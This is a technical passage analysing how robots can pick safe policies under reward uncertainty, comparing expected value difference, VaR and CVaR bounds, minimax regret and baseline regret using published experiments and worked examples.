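Brown and Niekum tested both bounds on random grids of 9 by 9 cells. The grids had eight kinds of terrain, each with its own feature. The robot could move in four directions but slipped to one side 30% of the time. The discount factor was 0.9. For each of 200 grids, they drew the true weights at random, found the optimal policy and used it to generate demonstrations of 100 steps. They set $\beta$ to 100 because these demonstrations were perfect. They evaluated the policy that was optimal for the most probable reward.

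They called a bound accurate if it was above the true EVD, which they could calculate because they had chosen the true reward. The feature-count bound was accurate in every world, while the VaR bounds were accurate in nearly all of them but much closer to the true EVD than the feature-count bound. After a few demonstrations, the VaR bounds were very close to the true EVD.

To test whether this works only for a policy that comes from the same posterior, Brown and Niekum took the true optimal policy and changed its action to a worse one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. After one demonstration, every bound except the 0.99-VaR bound became less accurate as more cells were changed. The feature-count bound overshot the true loss by about four times as much as the loosest VaR bound. After nine demonstrations, the VaR bounds stayed more than 95% accurate even with 64 cells changed.

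They also compared their method with a theoretical guarantee that Umar Syed and Robert Schapire had proved about a decade earlier. It states how many demonstrations certain algorithms need in order to come within a given distance of the demonstrator's return, and Brown and Niekum turned it around to get a bound for a fixed number $m$ of demonstrations:

$$\epsilon \le \frac{3}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\log\frac{2d}{\delta}}$$

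where $d$ is the number of features. Since the guarantee holds only for particular algorithms, they used one of those, Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, to produce the policy. The average bounds over 200 grids were as follows.

| | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95-VaR of EVD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 0.99-VaR of EVD | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
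| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

By Brown and Niekum's calculation, the theoretical bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to come down to 0.94.

The gap is even more striking once one works out how large a loss could possibly be. With features between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, no feature count can exceed 10. By the same inequality as above, no policy in these grids can have an EVD above 10. A bound of 142.59 therefore carries no information, and neither does one of 47.53. (The formula as printed gives about 102 for one demonstration, not 142.59, and with that figure the number of demonstrations needed would be nearer 11,800. The conclusion is the same.)

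Unlike Syed and Schapire's bound, the VaR bound requires a prior over rewards and a model of how the demonstrator makes mistakes. Both were nearly ideal in Brown and Niekum's experiment. They drew the true weights at random from the normalised set and used a uniform prior over the same set, and the demonstrations were optimal, as a $\beta$ of 100 very nearly assumes. If the prior and the demonstrator model are exactly right, the true reward behaves like one more draw from the posterior, so its loss will be at or below the 0.95-VaR at least 95% of the time. The 98% accuracy therefore shows that the sampling works and that the slight mismatch in the demonstrator model did no visible harm, but it is much weaker evidence that the bound would hold for demonstrations by a nurse.

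We also learn little from the experiment about how EVD compares with baseline regret. The demonstrator was optimal for the true reward, so the two losses were equal under that reward. Under every other reward in the posterior, baseline regret is no larger than EVD, so a VaR bound on baseline regret would have been at least as tight, provided the demonstrator's feature counts were known. Brown and Niekum did not run that comparison. The large improvement in their table comes from averaging over plausible rewards instead of guarding against all of them, not from using the optimal return as the reference value.

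### Ranking three drivers

The driving test had no true reward to recover. A car drives faster than the traffic on a three-lane highway and can leave the road on either side. The reward has six features, one for each of the five lanes (counting the two off-road strips) and one for collisions. Brown and Niekum gave the learner a single demonstration of 100 steps, in which the car changed lanes at random but never hit anything or left the road. They asked which of three policies was safest to use. One avoids other cars but prefers the right lane, one stays on the road but ignores other cars, and one stays on the road and tries to hit them.

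| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | 0.95-VaR of EVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Seeks collisions | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The figures are averages over 20 runs. The VaR bound ranks the drivers correctly, but the feature-count bound ranks the safe driver last, below the one that hits cars on purpose.

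A car is always in some lane but only occasionally in a collision, so lane counts can differ far more than collision counts. The safe driver spends much more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did, and the worst-case reward depends only on time in that lane. Brown and Niekum say in their conference slides that state occupancies distort the feature-count bound. The posterior gives this lane-only reward little probability, because a demonstrator who cared so much about the right lane would not keep moving in and out of it, and one who didn't mind collisions would not have avoided all of them.

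This is a nice but small result, with only three policies and a margin of 0.24 between the best two. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the reference value. A VaR bound on baseline regret would probably have produced the same order, because under rewards that penalize collisions heavily, the safe driver would score about as well as the demonstrator and the hostile driver would score far worse. Brown and Niekum went on to use the bound to improve a policy step by step as well as to choose between existing ones.

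### How the scale of each reward affects the choice

When the reward is known, its scale changes only the size of the EVD. Scale matters more over a posterior, because the rewards' relative scales determine which rewards dominate the tail of the EVD distribution.

Policies A, B and C show how much. Under $R_2$ they earned 5, 3 and 4. Multiply that reward by 10, so that they earn 50, 30 and 40, and leave $R_1$ and the probabilities alone. Nothing has changed about which policy is better under either reward. But the EVDs are now these:

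| | EVD under $R_1$ | EVD under $10 \times R_2$ | Largest EVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 4 | 10 | 10 |

The policy with the smallest worst-case EVD is B when the multiplier is below 2, C when it is from 2 to 7, and A when it is above 7. The policy with the best average return also changes from B to A when the multiplier is 10. The choice under the return objective changes in the opposite direction, from A to B. The choice under baseline regret remains C, the only policy that beats the demonstrator under both rewards, and no positive multiplier can change that.

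The demonstrations alone can't determine how large each candidate reward should be, because a larger reward has the same effect on the softmax as a larger $\beta$. Brown and Niekum fix the scale by convention, requiring the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1.

Other conventions would be equally reasonable. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1 instead. A reward that depends on a single feature has the same size under both rules, but one that spreads its weight evenly over eight features is $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ times as large under the second. If $R_1$ depended on a single feature and $R_2$ were spread evenly over eight, switching to the second rule would change the EVD choice from B to C.

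In a task that never ends, however, adding the same constant to the reward of every state doesn't change EVD, because it raises the return of every policy equally, including the optimal one. It can change which policy has the best worst-case return. If every policy earned 10 more under the original $R_2$, that policy would be B instead of A, even though the task would be the same. Baseline regret shares this advantage of EVD because it also subtracts a reference value.

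### Normalised EVD

A bound of 0.94 means little to a nurse, whatever the convention. To let people set a limit they can understand, the 2022 paper on demonstration sufficiency divides the EVD by the amount that the best policy gains over a random one:

$$\mathrm{nEVD}(\pi, R) = \frac{V^*_R - V^{\pi}_R}{V^*_R - V^{\pi_{\text{rand}}}_R}$$

where $\pi_{\text{rand}}$ chooses every action with equal probability. An optimal policy scores 0 and the random policy scores 1, and a policy worse than random scores above 1. Multiplying the reward by a positive number changes the top and bottom by the same factor, and a constant added to every reward cancels out. Brown's earlier suggestion of dividing by the optimal return also removes the multiplier, but a constant still changes the result.

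The robot stops asking for demonstrations when its upper bound on the 0.95-VaR of this ratio falls below a limit set by the user, such as 0.3. In simulated grid and driving tasks, stopping rules were compared by F1 score, which is 1 if the robot always stops when its policy is good enough and never before. The VaR rule scored close to 1 at every limit tested, from 0.1 to 0.5. It scored higher than a rule that tested the policy on held-out demonstrations, and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations. Eleven people then taught the robot with a limit of 0.3. It stopped after seeing actions in 22% of the states in the grid task and 25% in the driving task, while a rule that waited for the policy to stop changing needed 45% and 69%. People rated the resulting policies higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

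These results support normalised EVD as a stopping rule for a policy that the robot has already learned. Using it to choose a policy is less straightforward, because dividing by a different number for each reward changes the objective. Suppose a random policy earned 2 under $R_1$ and 1 under $R_2$, so that the divisors are 10 and 4. The largest normalised EVD is then 0.7 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.4 for C, so C is best, and it would remain best however the two rewards were rescaled. But 1 point lost under $R_2$ now counts as much as 2.5 points lost under $R_1$. If the original scales differed because $R_1$ described a situation with more at stake, normalising discards that information.

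Division also causes trouble when all policies earn similar returns under a reward. If the best policy earns 5.0, a random one 4.9 and the robot's 4.8, the robot has lost only 0.2, but its normalised EVD is 0.2/0.1 = 2. A few such rewards in the posterior can dominate the tail even though the choice of policy barely changes the return under them.

The same researchers returned to plain EVD when the robot had to decide where to ask for help. The robot computes the VaR of the EVD for each starting state and requests a demonstration from the state with the highest value. The optimal return is a natural reference here because a low return from some state might only mean that no policy could do well from there, while a high EVD means that, under some plausible reward, a better policy exists and a demonstration might reveal it. In the grid and driving simulations, this method reduced the share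 of states in which the robot needed a demonstration by about 13%.

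## Choosing a policy to minimise its loss against the optimum

A program can bound the EVD of a given policy by computing the policy's feature counts once and taking one dot product for each sampled reward. To find the policy with the lowest bound, it has to treat the feature counts as unknowns and search over all the policies the robot could follow. Even in the 9 by 9 grids, with four actions in each of 81 cells, there are about $6 \times 10^{48}$ deterministic policies.

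### Hill climbing on the bound

Brown and Niekum tried a simple search in a small grid of white and red cells with a goal in the centre. The robot saw one demonstration from one starting cell and had to work out what to do from another. The demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones, but not by how much. The search began with the policy for the most likely reward, under which red was only marginally worse. At each step, the program considered every change to a single cell's action and made the one that lowered the 0.99-VaR of EVD most. It stopped when no such change helped. The final policy avoided the red cells, in case they were much worse than white ones.

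This small example of optimising against EVD came three years before Brown asked how it would compare with the alternatives. It doesn't answer his question, because Brown and Niekum compared the final policy only with the starting one. A search for the best worst-case return would probably have avoided the red cells too, since they do the most damage under the rewards that make returns low. Hill climbing can also stop too early, at a policy that could be improved only by making two changes at once.

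Searching also weakens the guarantee, because the 95% confidence in the VaR bound holds for a policy chosen before the rewards were sampled. A search that tries thousands of policies on the same 500 rewards will favour those whose losses happen to be low on that sample, so the final bound is likely to be too low. The simplest remedy is to choose the policy with one set of samples and bound its EVD with a fresh set, which takes more computing but no more demonstrations.

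### Why minimise regret and not maximise the worst return

Regan and Boutilier worked on an exact version of this search eight years earlier, for a set of feasible rewards without probabilities. Most researchers then planning with uncertain decision processes used the maximin criterion, which selects the policy with the highest return under its worst feasible reward. Regan and Boutilier objected that this makes policies too conservative. Minimax regret penalises a policy under some reward only if another policy would have done better under that reward. It also gives a guarantee without needing a prior. If the chosen policy's largest regret is $\delta$, no other policy can beat it by more than $\delta$ under any feasible reward.

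A test of the idea used 20 random decision processes, each with 10 states and 5 actions. Each of the 50 pairs of state and action had an unknown reward, and the program had only an interval for each reward. It could ask the user whether a reward was above the midpoint of its interval, so every answer halved one interval. One version always asked about the widest interval. Another weighted each interval's width by how often the current policy, or the best rival policy, took that action in that state.

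The weighted questions worked much better. With them, the minimax-regret program found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. The intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length at the end, because most of the rewards did not affect the choice. Asking about the widest interval cut the total length to 15.6%, but reduced regret more slowly.

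Regan and Boutilier also ran a maximin version, which maximises the worst-case return. Except at the very start, its policies had lower worst-case returns than those of the regret version. With the same information, a maximin policy can't have a lower worst-case return than any other policy, but the regret version's questions were better and left fewer rewards to guard against. The regret version also had much lower loss under the true reward, though that loss is EVD, the quantity it was designed to keep small.

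In a larger test, two computer servers shared three units of resources, which gave 90 states, 10 actions and 900 rewards. The regret version reduced the true loss almost to zero after 200 questions. Its questions covered only 12% of the rewards, compared with 68% for the maximin version. This is good evidence for using EVD to decide what to ask, but weaker evidence for using it to choose a policy when no one can answer more questions.

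### How to compute a minimax-regret policy

A program can represent a policy by its visitation frequencies $f$, in which case the problem is to make $\delta$ as small as possible subject to

$$r \cdot g - r \cdot f \le \delta \quad \text{for every feasible reward } r \text{ and every policy } g$$

For a fixed reward and rival policy, this is a linear constraint on $f$, but there are infinitely many such constraints. The regret of a fixed policy is convex in the reward, so the worst reward is always at a corner of the feasible set. This doesn't help much, because fifty independent intervals have $2^{50}$ corners, or about $10^{15}$.

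Regan and Boutilier therefore add constraints only as they need them:

1. The master problem, a linear program, finds the policy whose largest regret is smallest over a short list of rewards, each paired with its optimal policy.
2. The subproblem, a mixed-integer program, takes this policy and searches the whole feasible set for the reward and rival policy under which it loses most.
3. If this loss is no larger than the master problem's value, the policy is optimal. Otherwise, the program adds the new pair to the list and goes back to step 1.

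The master problem's value is a lower bound on the true minimax regret, because its adversary has only a short list to choose from, and the subproblem's value is an upper bound, because it is the largest regret of an actual policy. A user can therefore stop early and know how far from optimal the policy could be. In the tests, the gap between the two values shrank quickly at first.

The subproblem takes most of the computing time because it multiplies two unknowns, the reward and the rival policy, and needs a binary variable for each state-action pair. Regan and Boutilier sped it up greatly by letting those variables take fractional values. The average error in minimax regret was well under 10%, but the approximation can miss the worst reward, so the resulting figure is a lower bound and can't serve as a safety guarantee. Maximin needed only two linear programs.

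A cleverer method is unlikely to avoid this difficulty altogether. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, credit Xu and Mannor with proving in 2009 that the problem is NP-hard. Xu and Mannor also found a linear program for the problem, but it needs a list of all the policies that are optimal for at least one feasible reward. The program then computes how to mix those policies.

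Oh and Kim found a faster way to compile that list. A policy is optimal for a reward if no single change of action would improve it, and each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the reward. Each policy on the list is therefore optimal throughout a region with flat boundaries, and together the regions cover the feasible set. The algorithm starts from any reward, finds the optimal policy and the boundaries of its region, crosses each boundary, and repeats until it finds no new policies. Oh and Kim report that it was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method by Regan and Boutilier. Its running time is proportional to the number of policies on the list, which can still be very large.

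### When the effects of actions are also uncertain

All these methods assume that the robot knows what its actions do. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, allow the transition function to be uncertain as well. They start by splitting regret into steps. They work with undiscounted costs, but for discounted rewards the same identity is

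$$\mathrm{EVD}(\pi, R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(V^*_R(s_t) - Q^*_R(s_t, a_t)\right) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

The bracketed term is the value lost by taking action $a_t$ once and acting optimally afterwards. EVD is the discounted sum of these losses along the policy's path.

This suggests working backwards from the goal and letting an adversary pick the worst model at each step. Rigter and colleagues claimed that the method is exact if the uncertainties at different states and actions are independent. In 2023, they attached a corrigendum that describes an error in the original paper, and a small example shows that the claim can't be right as it stands. Suppose a driver can take a direct road, or drive to a junction for free and continue by the left or the right road. Each of the three roads independently has a toll of 0 or 1. A driver who plans to go to the junction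 and turn left can lose at most 1, because the toll for the whole trip is never more than 1. But the step-by-step method gives a regret of 2, because it lets the adversary change the right road's toll between steps. At the first step, the adversary sets the direct road's toll to 0 and the other two to 1, so driving to the junction loses 1. At the junction, the adversary changes the right road's toll to 0, so turning left loses another 1.

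The result is still a valid upper bound, because the adversary can keep the same model throughout. Rigter and colleagues tighten the bound by making the adversary keep each model for $n$ steps. Larger values of $n$ gave better policies in simulations of disaster rescue, medical treatment and underwater navigation, but the policies took longer to compute.

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even when the list of possible environments is finite. The proof encodes the problem of choosing true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that every clause is satisfied. Each variable becomes a state, where the robot's action sets it to true or false, and each clause becomes an environment, where the robot succeeds if it satisfies that clause. A policy has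 zero regret in every environment only if it satisfies the whole formula. The printed proof doesn't account for discounting, which would reduce the reward for satisfying a clause late, but making every successful path equally long fixes this. The rewards are the same in every environment, so uncertain transitions alone make the problem hard.

The KAPS algorithm fixes a policy's actions one state at a time. If, in some environment, even the best policy compatible with the actions fixed so far loses too much, KAPS discards every policy compatible with those actions. In tests with a five-minute limit, KAPS proved its policy optimal on 9 of 13 problems, while an older mixed-integer program did so on 3.

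Three of the problems concerned machine maintenance, with uncertainty only about costs, so they are the closest to a robot with an uncertain reward. The largest of the three had 501 states and 18 possible sets of costs, and KAPS solved it in 9 seconds. A much cruder method found an equally good policy in about a second, by computing the best policy for each set of costs and keeping the one with the smallest maximum regret. But in a taxi problem with unreliable passengers, the cruder method's policy had a maximum regret of 21.3, against 12.5 for KAPS.

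### Why VaR is hard to minimise

A reward posterior makes the problem easier because the transitions are the same for every reward, so each policy has only one set of visitation frequencies, and because the program has a finite list of sampled rewards instead of a continuous set. Whether the optimisation is then easy depends on how one summarises the losses.

With 500 samples, the VaR bound was the 483rd loss in ascending order, so the 17 largest losses did not affect it. If the 17 rewards to ignore were known, a linear program could minimise the largest of the other losses. But there are about $10^{31}$ ways to choose 17 rewards from 500, and the best choice depends on the policy.

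Because VaR is not subadditive, it is also hard to minimise by changing the policy gradually. If policy P loses 10 under only one of ten equally likely rewards, and policy Q loses 10 under only one other, both have a 0.9-VaR of 0, but a policy that follows each of them half the time has a 0.9-VaR of 5. A search that improves the policy in small steps can therefore get stuck if reaching a much better policy means first passing through worse ones.

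Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty*, found that some percentile criteria for rewards and transitions can be optimised efficiently, while others are "highly intractable". A list of samples from an arbitrary posterior has no convenient structure that would make optimisation easier.

### The linear program for CVaR of EVD

CVaR avoids the choice of which rewards to ignore. Its formula is already a minimum over $\sigma$, so a program can find the best policy by minimising over $\sigma$ and the policy at the same time. The loss under sampled reward $R_i$ is $V^*_{R_i} - r_i \cdot f$, where $r_i$ lists the rewards for each pair of state and action. The optimal return $V^*_{R_i}$ looks like a complication, since it is itself the answer to an optimisation problem. But it doesn't depend on $f$, so the program can compute it beforehand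 and treat it as a constant. If $\xi_i$ stands for the excess of loss $i$ over $\sigma$, the whole problem is

$$\begin{aligned} \min_{f,\,\sigma,\,\xi} \quad & \sigma + \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\, \xi_i \\ \text{subject to} \quad & \xi_i \ge V^*_{R_i} - r_i \cdot f - \sigma \;\text{ and }\; \xi_i \ge 0 && \text{for each sampled reward} \\ & \sum_a f(s,a) = P_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} T(s \mid s',a')\, f(s',a') && \text{for each state} \\ & f(s,a) \ge 0 && \text{for each state and action} \end{aligned}$$

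Here $p_i$ is the probability of reward $i$, usually $1/N$, $P_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, and $T$ is the transition function. The equation for each state requires the robot's discounted time there to come from starting there or arriving from somewhere else, so $f$ always describes a possible policy. Dividing $f(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives the probability of action $a$ in that state.

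The objective and constraints are all linear. For a 9 by 9 grid with four actions and 500 samples, there are 825 variables and 581 constraints, not counting the conditions that certain variables are at least zero. This is a small problem for a modern solver, and the sampler will usually have already solved the decision problem for each sampled reward.

Replacing the constants $V^*_{R_i}$ with the demonstrator's returns or with zeros gives a program for one of the two objectives that Brown and colleagues had already optimised, so the third version that Brown suggested is easy to build. If $1-\alpha$ is no larger than the probability of any single sample, the program with $V^*_{R_i}$ becomes Regan and Boutilier's master problem with every sampled reward on the list. It needs no subproblem because the adversary can choose only from that list. Since regret is convex in the reward, the resulting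 bound also covers every weighted average of the sampled rewards, but not other rewards.

For policies A and B at $\alpha = 0.9$, the program finds the same mixture as before, which follows B with probability 7/9 and has a CVaR of about 1.56. Below $\alpha = 5/14$, or about 0.36, the solution is simply B. A solver also reports how strongly each constraint affects the result. At $\alpha = 0.9$ these figures are 2/9 for $R_1$ and 7/9 for $R_2$, the probabilities that the adversary would assign to the two rewards. With a longer list of rewards, most of the figures would be zero, and an engineer could use the others to decide which rewards to ask the nurse about.

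A hospital might not want a robot that chooses between lifts at random. But requiring a deterministic policy can make the problem NP-hard again, even with two sampled rewards. Suppose the robot faces a series of choices, and at choice $i$ it can earn $a_i$ points under $R_1$ or the same number under $R_2$, but not both. (With discounting, later rewards can be larger to compensate.) The robot minimises the larger of its two EVDs by dividing the points between $R_1$ and $R_2$ as evenly as possible. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is a standard NP-hard problem. The engineer could first solve the linear program, which gives a lower bound on the CVaR of any deterministic policy, and then look for a deterministic policy close to that bound.

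### A useless policy can change the choice

The main objection to this objective is that the optimal return depends on which policies are available. Adding policy D changed the earlier choice between single policies, but this is not surprising because D was quite a good policy. It earned 2 and 12, and if mixtures were allowed, the linear program would use it almost half the time.

Policy F is a harder case for defenders of EVD. It earns −20 under $R_1$ and 12 under $R_2$, for an average of −4.

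| | Return under $R_1$ | Return under $R_2$ | Largest EVD without F | Largest EVD with F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 12 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| F | −20 | 12 | – | 32 |

The EVD choice is B without F and A with F, although F has by far the largest EVD. Mixing the policies does not prevent this change. Without F, the linear program chooses B with probability 7/9 and A otherwise. With F, it always chooses A. Adding F therefore lowers the average return from 6.94 to 5, even though the robot never follows F. The mixtures chosen under the return objective and baseline regret do not change when F is added.

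Nobody can pad a robot's list of policies in the way that Anderson and Zachary feared for public tenders, because the list consists of everything that the robot's actions make possible. Mistakes in the model can still distort the loss, however. If a faulty simulator let the robot raise a patient instantly, the optimal return would be far too high under every reward that values progress. All real policies would seem to lose a lot under those rewards, and the optimiser would move towards the fast lift to reduce the loss.

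The same problem can arise with policies that the hospital forbids. If an engineer rules out F when choosing a policy but not when computing the optimal returns, the optimal return under $R_2$ is still F's, and the robot still follows A. Both calculations have to use the same constraints on what the robot may do.

There is a better reply when the robot might learn the true reward before it acts, because F is then useful as the best policy under $R_2$. Lutz and colleagues study this situation, in which an operator prepares a few policies in advance and picks one after finding out which environment is the real one. In their tests, the largest reduction in regret always came from preparing two policies instead of one. Here, the best pair is B and F, which together have no regret under either reward, even though F is the worst single policy. The rise in the lowest achievable EVD from 1.56 to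 7 correctly shows that finding out which reward is right has become more valuable, so a robot that asks for another demonstration when its EVD bound is high would be right to do so.

This reply fails if the robot has to act without learning anything more. No sensible policy can then earn F's 12 points under $R_2$, so there is little reason to give up almost 2 points of average return because of them. An engineer in that situation has good reason to prefer a reference value that doesn't change with the list of policies.

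## The case for measuring loss against a demonstrator

The demonstrator's return can serve as the reference value, and it belongs to a policy that someone has already carried out, usually to other people's satisfaction. Suppose a robot learns to lift patients from a nurse whom the hospital already trusts to do it. If an engineer can show that the robot does at least as well as she does, under every plausible account of what she was trying to achieve, the hospital risks little by using it. A comparison with the optimal policy for a sampled reward doesn't offer this reassurance, because no one has tried that policy and people may not want it if the sampled reward is wrong.

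In the patient-lift example, suppose the two sets of weights are equally probable, $\alpha$ is at least 0.5, and the robot can perform any of the three lifts or choose between them at random. The three objectives then lead to these choices:

| Objective | Choice | Largest shortfall from the nurse | Largest shortfall from the best lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Gentle lift | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Baseline regret | Nurse's lift | 0.00 | 0.40 |
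| EVD | Fast lift 44% of the time, nurse's lift 56% | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Minimising EVD roughly halves the largest shortfall from the best lift, but the robot then does worse than the nurse if jolting matters most. Minimising baseline regret makes the robot copy her. This gives up a possible gain of 0.40 but guarantees that patients are no worse off than before. A hospital that has to justify replacing the nurse may well prefer that.

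### A game against an adversary

Syed and Schapire, whose sample bound Brown and Niekum tested, treated learning from a demonstrator as a game. The learner picks a policy, and an adversary picks the reward weights under which that policy gains least over the demonstrator:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{w} \; w^\top\left(\Phi(\pi) - \Phi(\pi_E)\right) \quad \text{with} \quad w \ge 0, \;\; \sum_j w_j = 1$$

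The weights can't be negative because the method assumes that people know which features are good and which are bad. A bad feature, such as jolting, would be entered as a negative number, so that more of every feature is better. The learner can always copy the demonstrator and score zero, so the value of the game is never below zero. It is above zero if some policy improves on the demonstrator in every feature. In 2008, Syed and Schapire, with Michael Bowling, solved the game with a single linear program over visitation frequencies, a method they called Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning (LPAL).

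With the three lifts, the solution is to copy the nurse. A fourth lift with feature counts of 7.5 for progress and 0.8 for jolting would beat the nurse by at least 0.2 whatever weights the adversary picks, so the learner would no longer have to copy her.

Brown and colleagues raise two objections to LPAL. It needs a very accurate estimate of the demonstrator's feature counts, and its adversary may pick a reward that flatly contradicts the demonstrations. They also wanted a method that works when nobody knows which features are good. For their experiments, they therefore changed LPAL to allow negative weights, which turns the objective into

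$$\min_{\pi} \; \|\Phi(\pi) - \Phi(\pi_E)\|_\infty$$

This is the feature-count bound that Brown and Niekum had used for comparison. The change lets the adversary penalize any departure from the demonstrator, including an improvement. The fourth lift scores −0.5 because the adversary can put a weight of −1 on progress. Only a policy with exactly the demonstrator's feature counts achieves the best possible score, which is zero. The version of LPAL that Brown and colleagues tested can therefore only imitate a demonstrator, while the original can outperform one.

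### Improving on a policy already in use

A company that wants to replace a working policy faces much the same problem as the hospital. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, assume that the company knows its reward function but has only an estimate of what its actions do, with a bound on the error for each state and action. They look for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the current one across all models within those bounds.

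One of their examples shows why both policies have to be compared under the same model. Under one model, the new policy earns 11 and the current one 10. Under another, they earn −9 and −10. The new policy is better by 1 in both cases, but a common safety test rejects it because its worst return, −9, is less than the current policy's best, 10. Even the current policy would fail this test. An engineer could make the same mistake with uncertain rewards by comparing a lower bound on the robot's return with a separately computed upper bound on the nurse's. Subtracting the two returns under each sampled reward before summarising the differences avoids this mistake.

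Petrik and colleagues prove that their policy is never worse than the current one under the true model if the error bounds hold. They also prove that its loss against the optimum is at most the current policy's loss, and at most an amount that depends on the model errors along the paths of the optimal and current policies. Optimising for the estimated model gives no safety guarantee, and the bound on the resulting policy's loss depends on the largest model error anywhere.

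They say that the extension to uncertain rewards is straightforward, but they leave it out. With known transitions and linear rewards, it goes as follows. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy whose largest baseline regret over a set of rewards is smallest, and suppose the set contains the true reward $R^*$, with weights $w^*$ and optimal policy $\pi^*$. Copying the demonstrator has zero baseline regret under every reward, so the largest baseline regret of $\hat\pi$ can't be above zero. This means that $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as the demonstrator under $R^*$, and its EVD is at most the demonstrator's gap $G(R^*)$. The largest baseline regret of $\hat\pi$ is also no greater than that of $\pi^*$, which gives a second bound:

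$$\begin{aligned} \mathrm{EVD}(\hat\pi, R^*) &\le G(R^*) + \max_{R}\, \mathrm{BR}(\pi^*, R) \\ &= \max_{w}\, (w^* - w)^\top \left(\Phi(\pi^*) - \Phi(\pi_E)\right) \end{aligned}$$

The loss is therefore small if the demonstrator is nearly optimal, or if the remaining uncertainty is only about features that the demonstrator and the optimal policy encounter about equally often. If progress matters most in the lift example, the two bounds are 0.40 and 0.80. The nurse's lift, which baseline regret selects, loses exactly 0.40.

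Petrik and colleagues also show that the best policy may have to be random. In their example, the current policy earns 2 under one model and 1 under the other. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and a second earns 2 and 2. Neither alternative improves on the current policy under both models, but choosing between them with a fair coin improves on it by 0.5 under each. If the two models were two rewards, the demonstrator's gap would be 1 under both, so minimising EVD would give the same random policy.

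Their problem is NP-hard because an adversary has to choose one set of transitions that affects both policies. This difficulty goes away when only the rewards are uncertain and the policy may be random, since the linear program for CVaR works with any reference value.

For uncertain transitions, Petrik and colleagues use an approximation that treats the effects of the current policy's own actions as known exactly. They tested it on a grid that represented customers using a website and on a problem of buying and selling energy with a battery. When data were scarce, it improved on the current policy more than the other methods did, because it kept the current actions wherever the model was poor. But if the current policy's effects are known, its return is the same under every model, so subtracting that return doesn't change which policy is best. The approximation therefore maximises the worst-case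 return over a smaller set of models. Its success supports staying close to a familiar policy, but it isn't a test of the exact baseline-regret objective.

### How BROIL works

The method in Brown and colleagues' 2020 paper is called Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning, or BROIL. It replaces the adversary's free choice of reward with a posterior, so an improbable reward has little influence. With baseline regret as the loss, the steps are these:

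1. Draw rewards from the posterior, with weights $w_i$ and probabilities $p_i$.
2. Estimate the demonstrator's feature counts from $m$ demonstrated trajectories, by adding up the discounted features along each one and averaging: $\hat\mu_E = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\tau}\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t, a_t)$.
3. Write the loss under each reward as $L_i = w_i^\top \hat\mu_E - r_i \cdot f$, where $f$ lists the unknown visitation frequencies of the robot's policy.
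4. Find the frequencies that minimise a weighted sum of the average loss and the CVaR.

The optimisation in step 4 is

$$\min_{f} \;\; \lambda \sum_i p_i L_i + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)$$

where CVaR, the constraints on $f$ and the conversion of $f$ into a policy all work as in the program for EVD. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance. At $\lambda = 1$ only the average matters, and at $\lambda = 0$ only the tail does.

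With policies A and B from the earlier example, $\lambda$ matters as much as the reference value. Baseline regret leads to a mixture that follows B with probability 4/9 as long as $\lambda$ is below about 0.44. Above that, the robot always follows B. The return objective and EVD start from different policies at $\lambda = 0$ but switch to B at the same value of $\lambda$, because in all three cases only the loss under $R_2$ keeps the robot from following B more often. An engineer who gives the average at least half the weight would therefore get the same policy from any of the three objectives in this example.

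At $\lambda = 0$, BROIL offers a probabilistic version of Petrik and colleagues' guarantee. Copying the demonstrator gives zero baseline regret under every reward, so the lowest achievable CVaR is at most zero. VaR never exceeds CVaR, so the chosen policy does at least as well as the demonstrator with posterior probability at least $\alpha$. The guarantee requires $\hat\mu_E$ to be achievable by the robot. If $\hat\mu_E$ comes from a few lucky trajectories, the lowest CVaR can be above zero. The guarantee can also fail when $\lambda$ is above zero, since the optimiser may then choose a policy with a better average but a worse tail.

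Once the rewards had been sampled, Brown and colleagues solved the program for a grid of 3,600 cells in about two minutes on a laptop.

### One demonstration on a red and white grid

Brown and colleagues compared baseline regret with the return objective on a small grid with an exit in the bottom right corner. The cells were red or white, and each colour had an unknown penalty. The robot saw one demonstration, which reached the exit through white cells only. It had no demonstration from the top right, where the shortest way out passes through red. The researchers sampled the posterior with $\beta = 10$ and used $\alpha = 0.95$.

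At $\lambda = 0$, the baseline-regret version avoided red cells completely, while the return version took a shortcut through a red cell on the far right. As $\lambda$ rose, the baseline-regret version crossed red cells more readily, and at $\lambda = 1$ it took the shortcut too. Brown reports in the dissertation that the baseline-regret version produced four different policies, with changes at $\lambda$ values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7.

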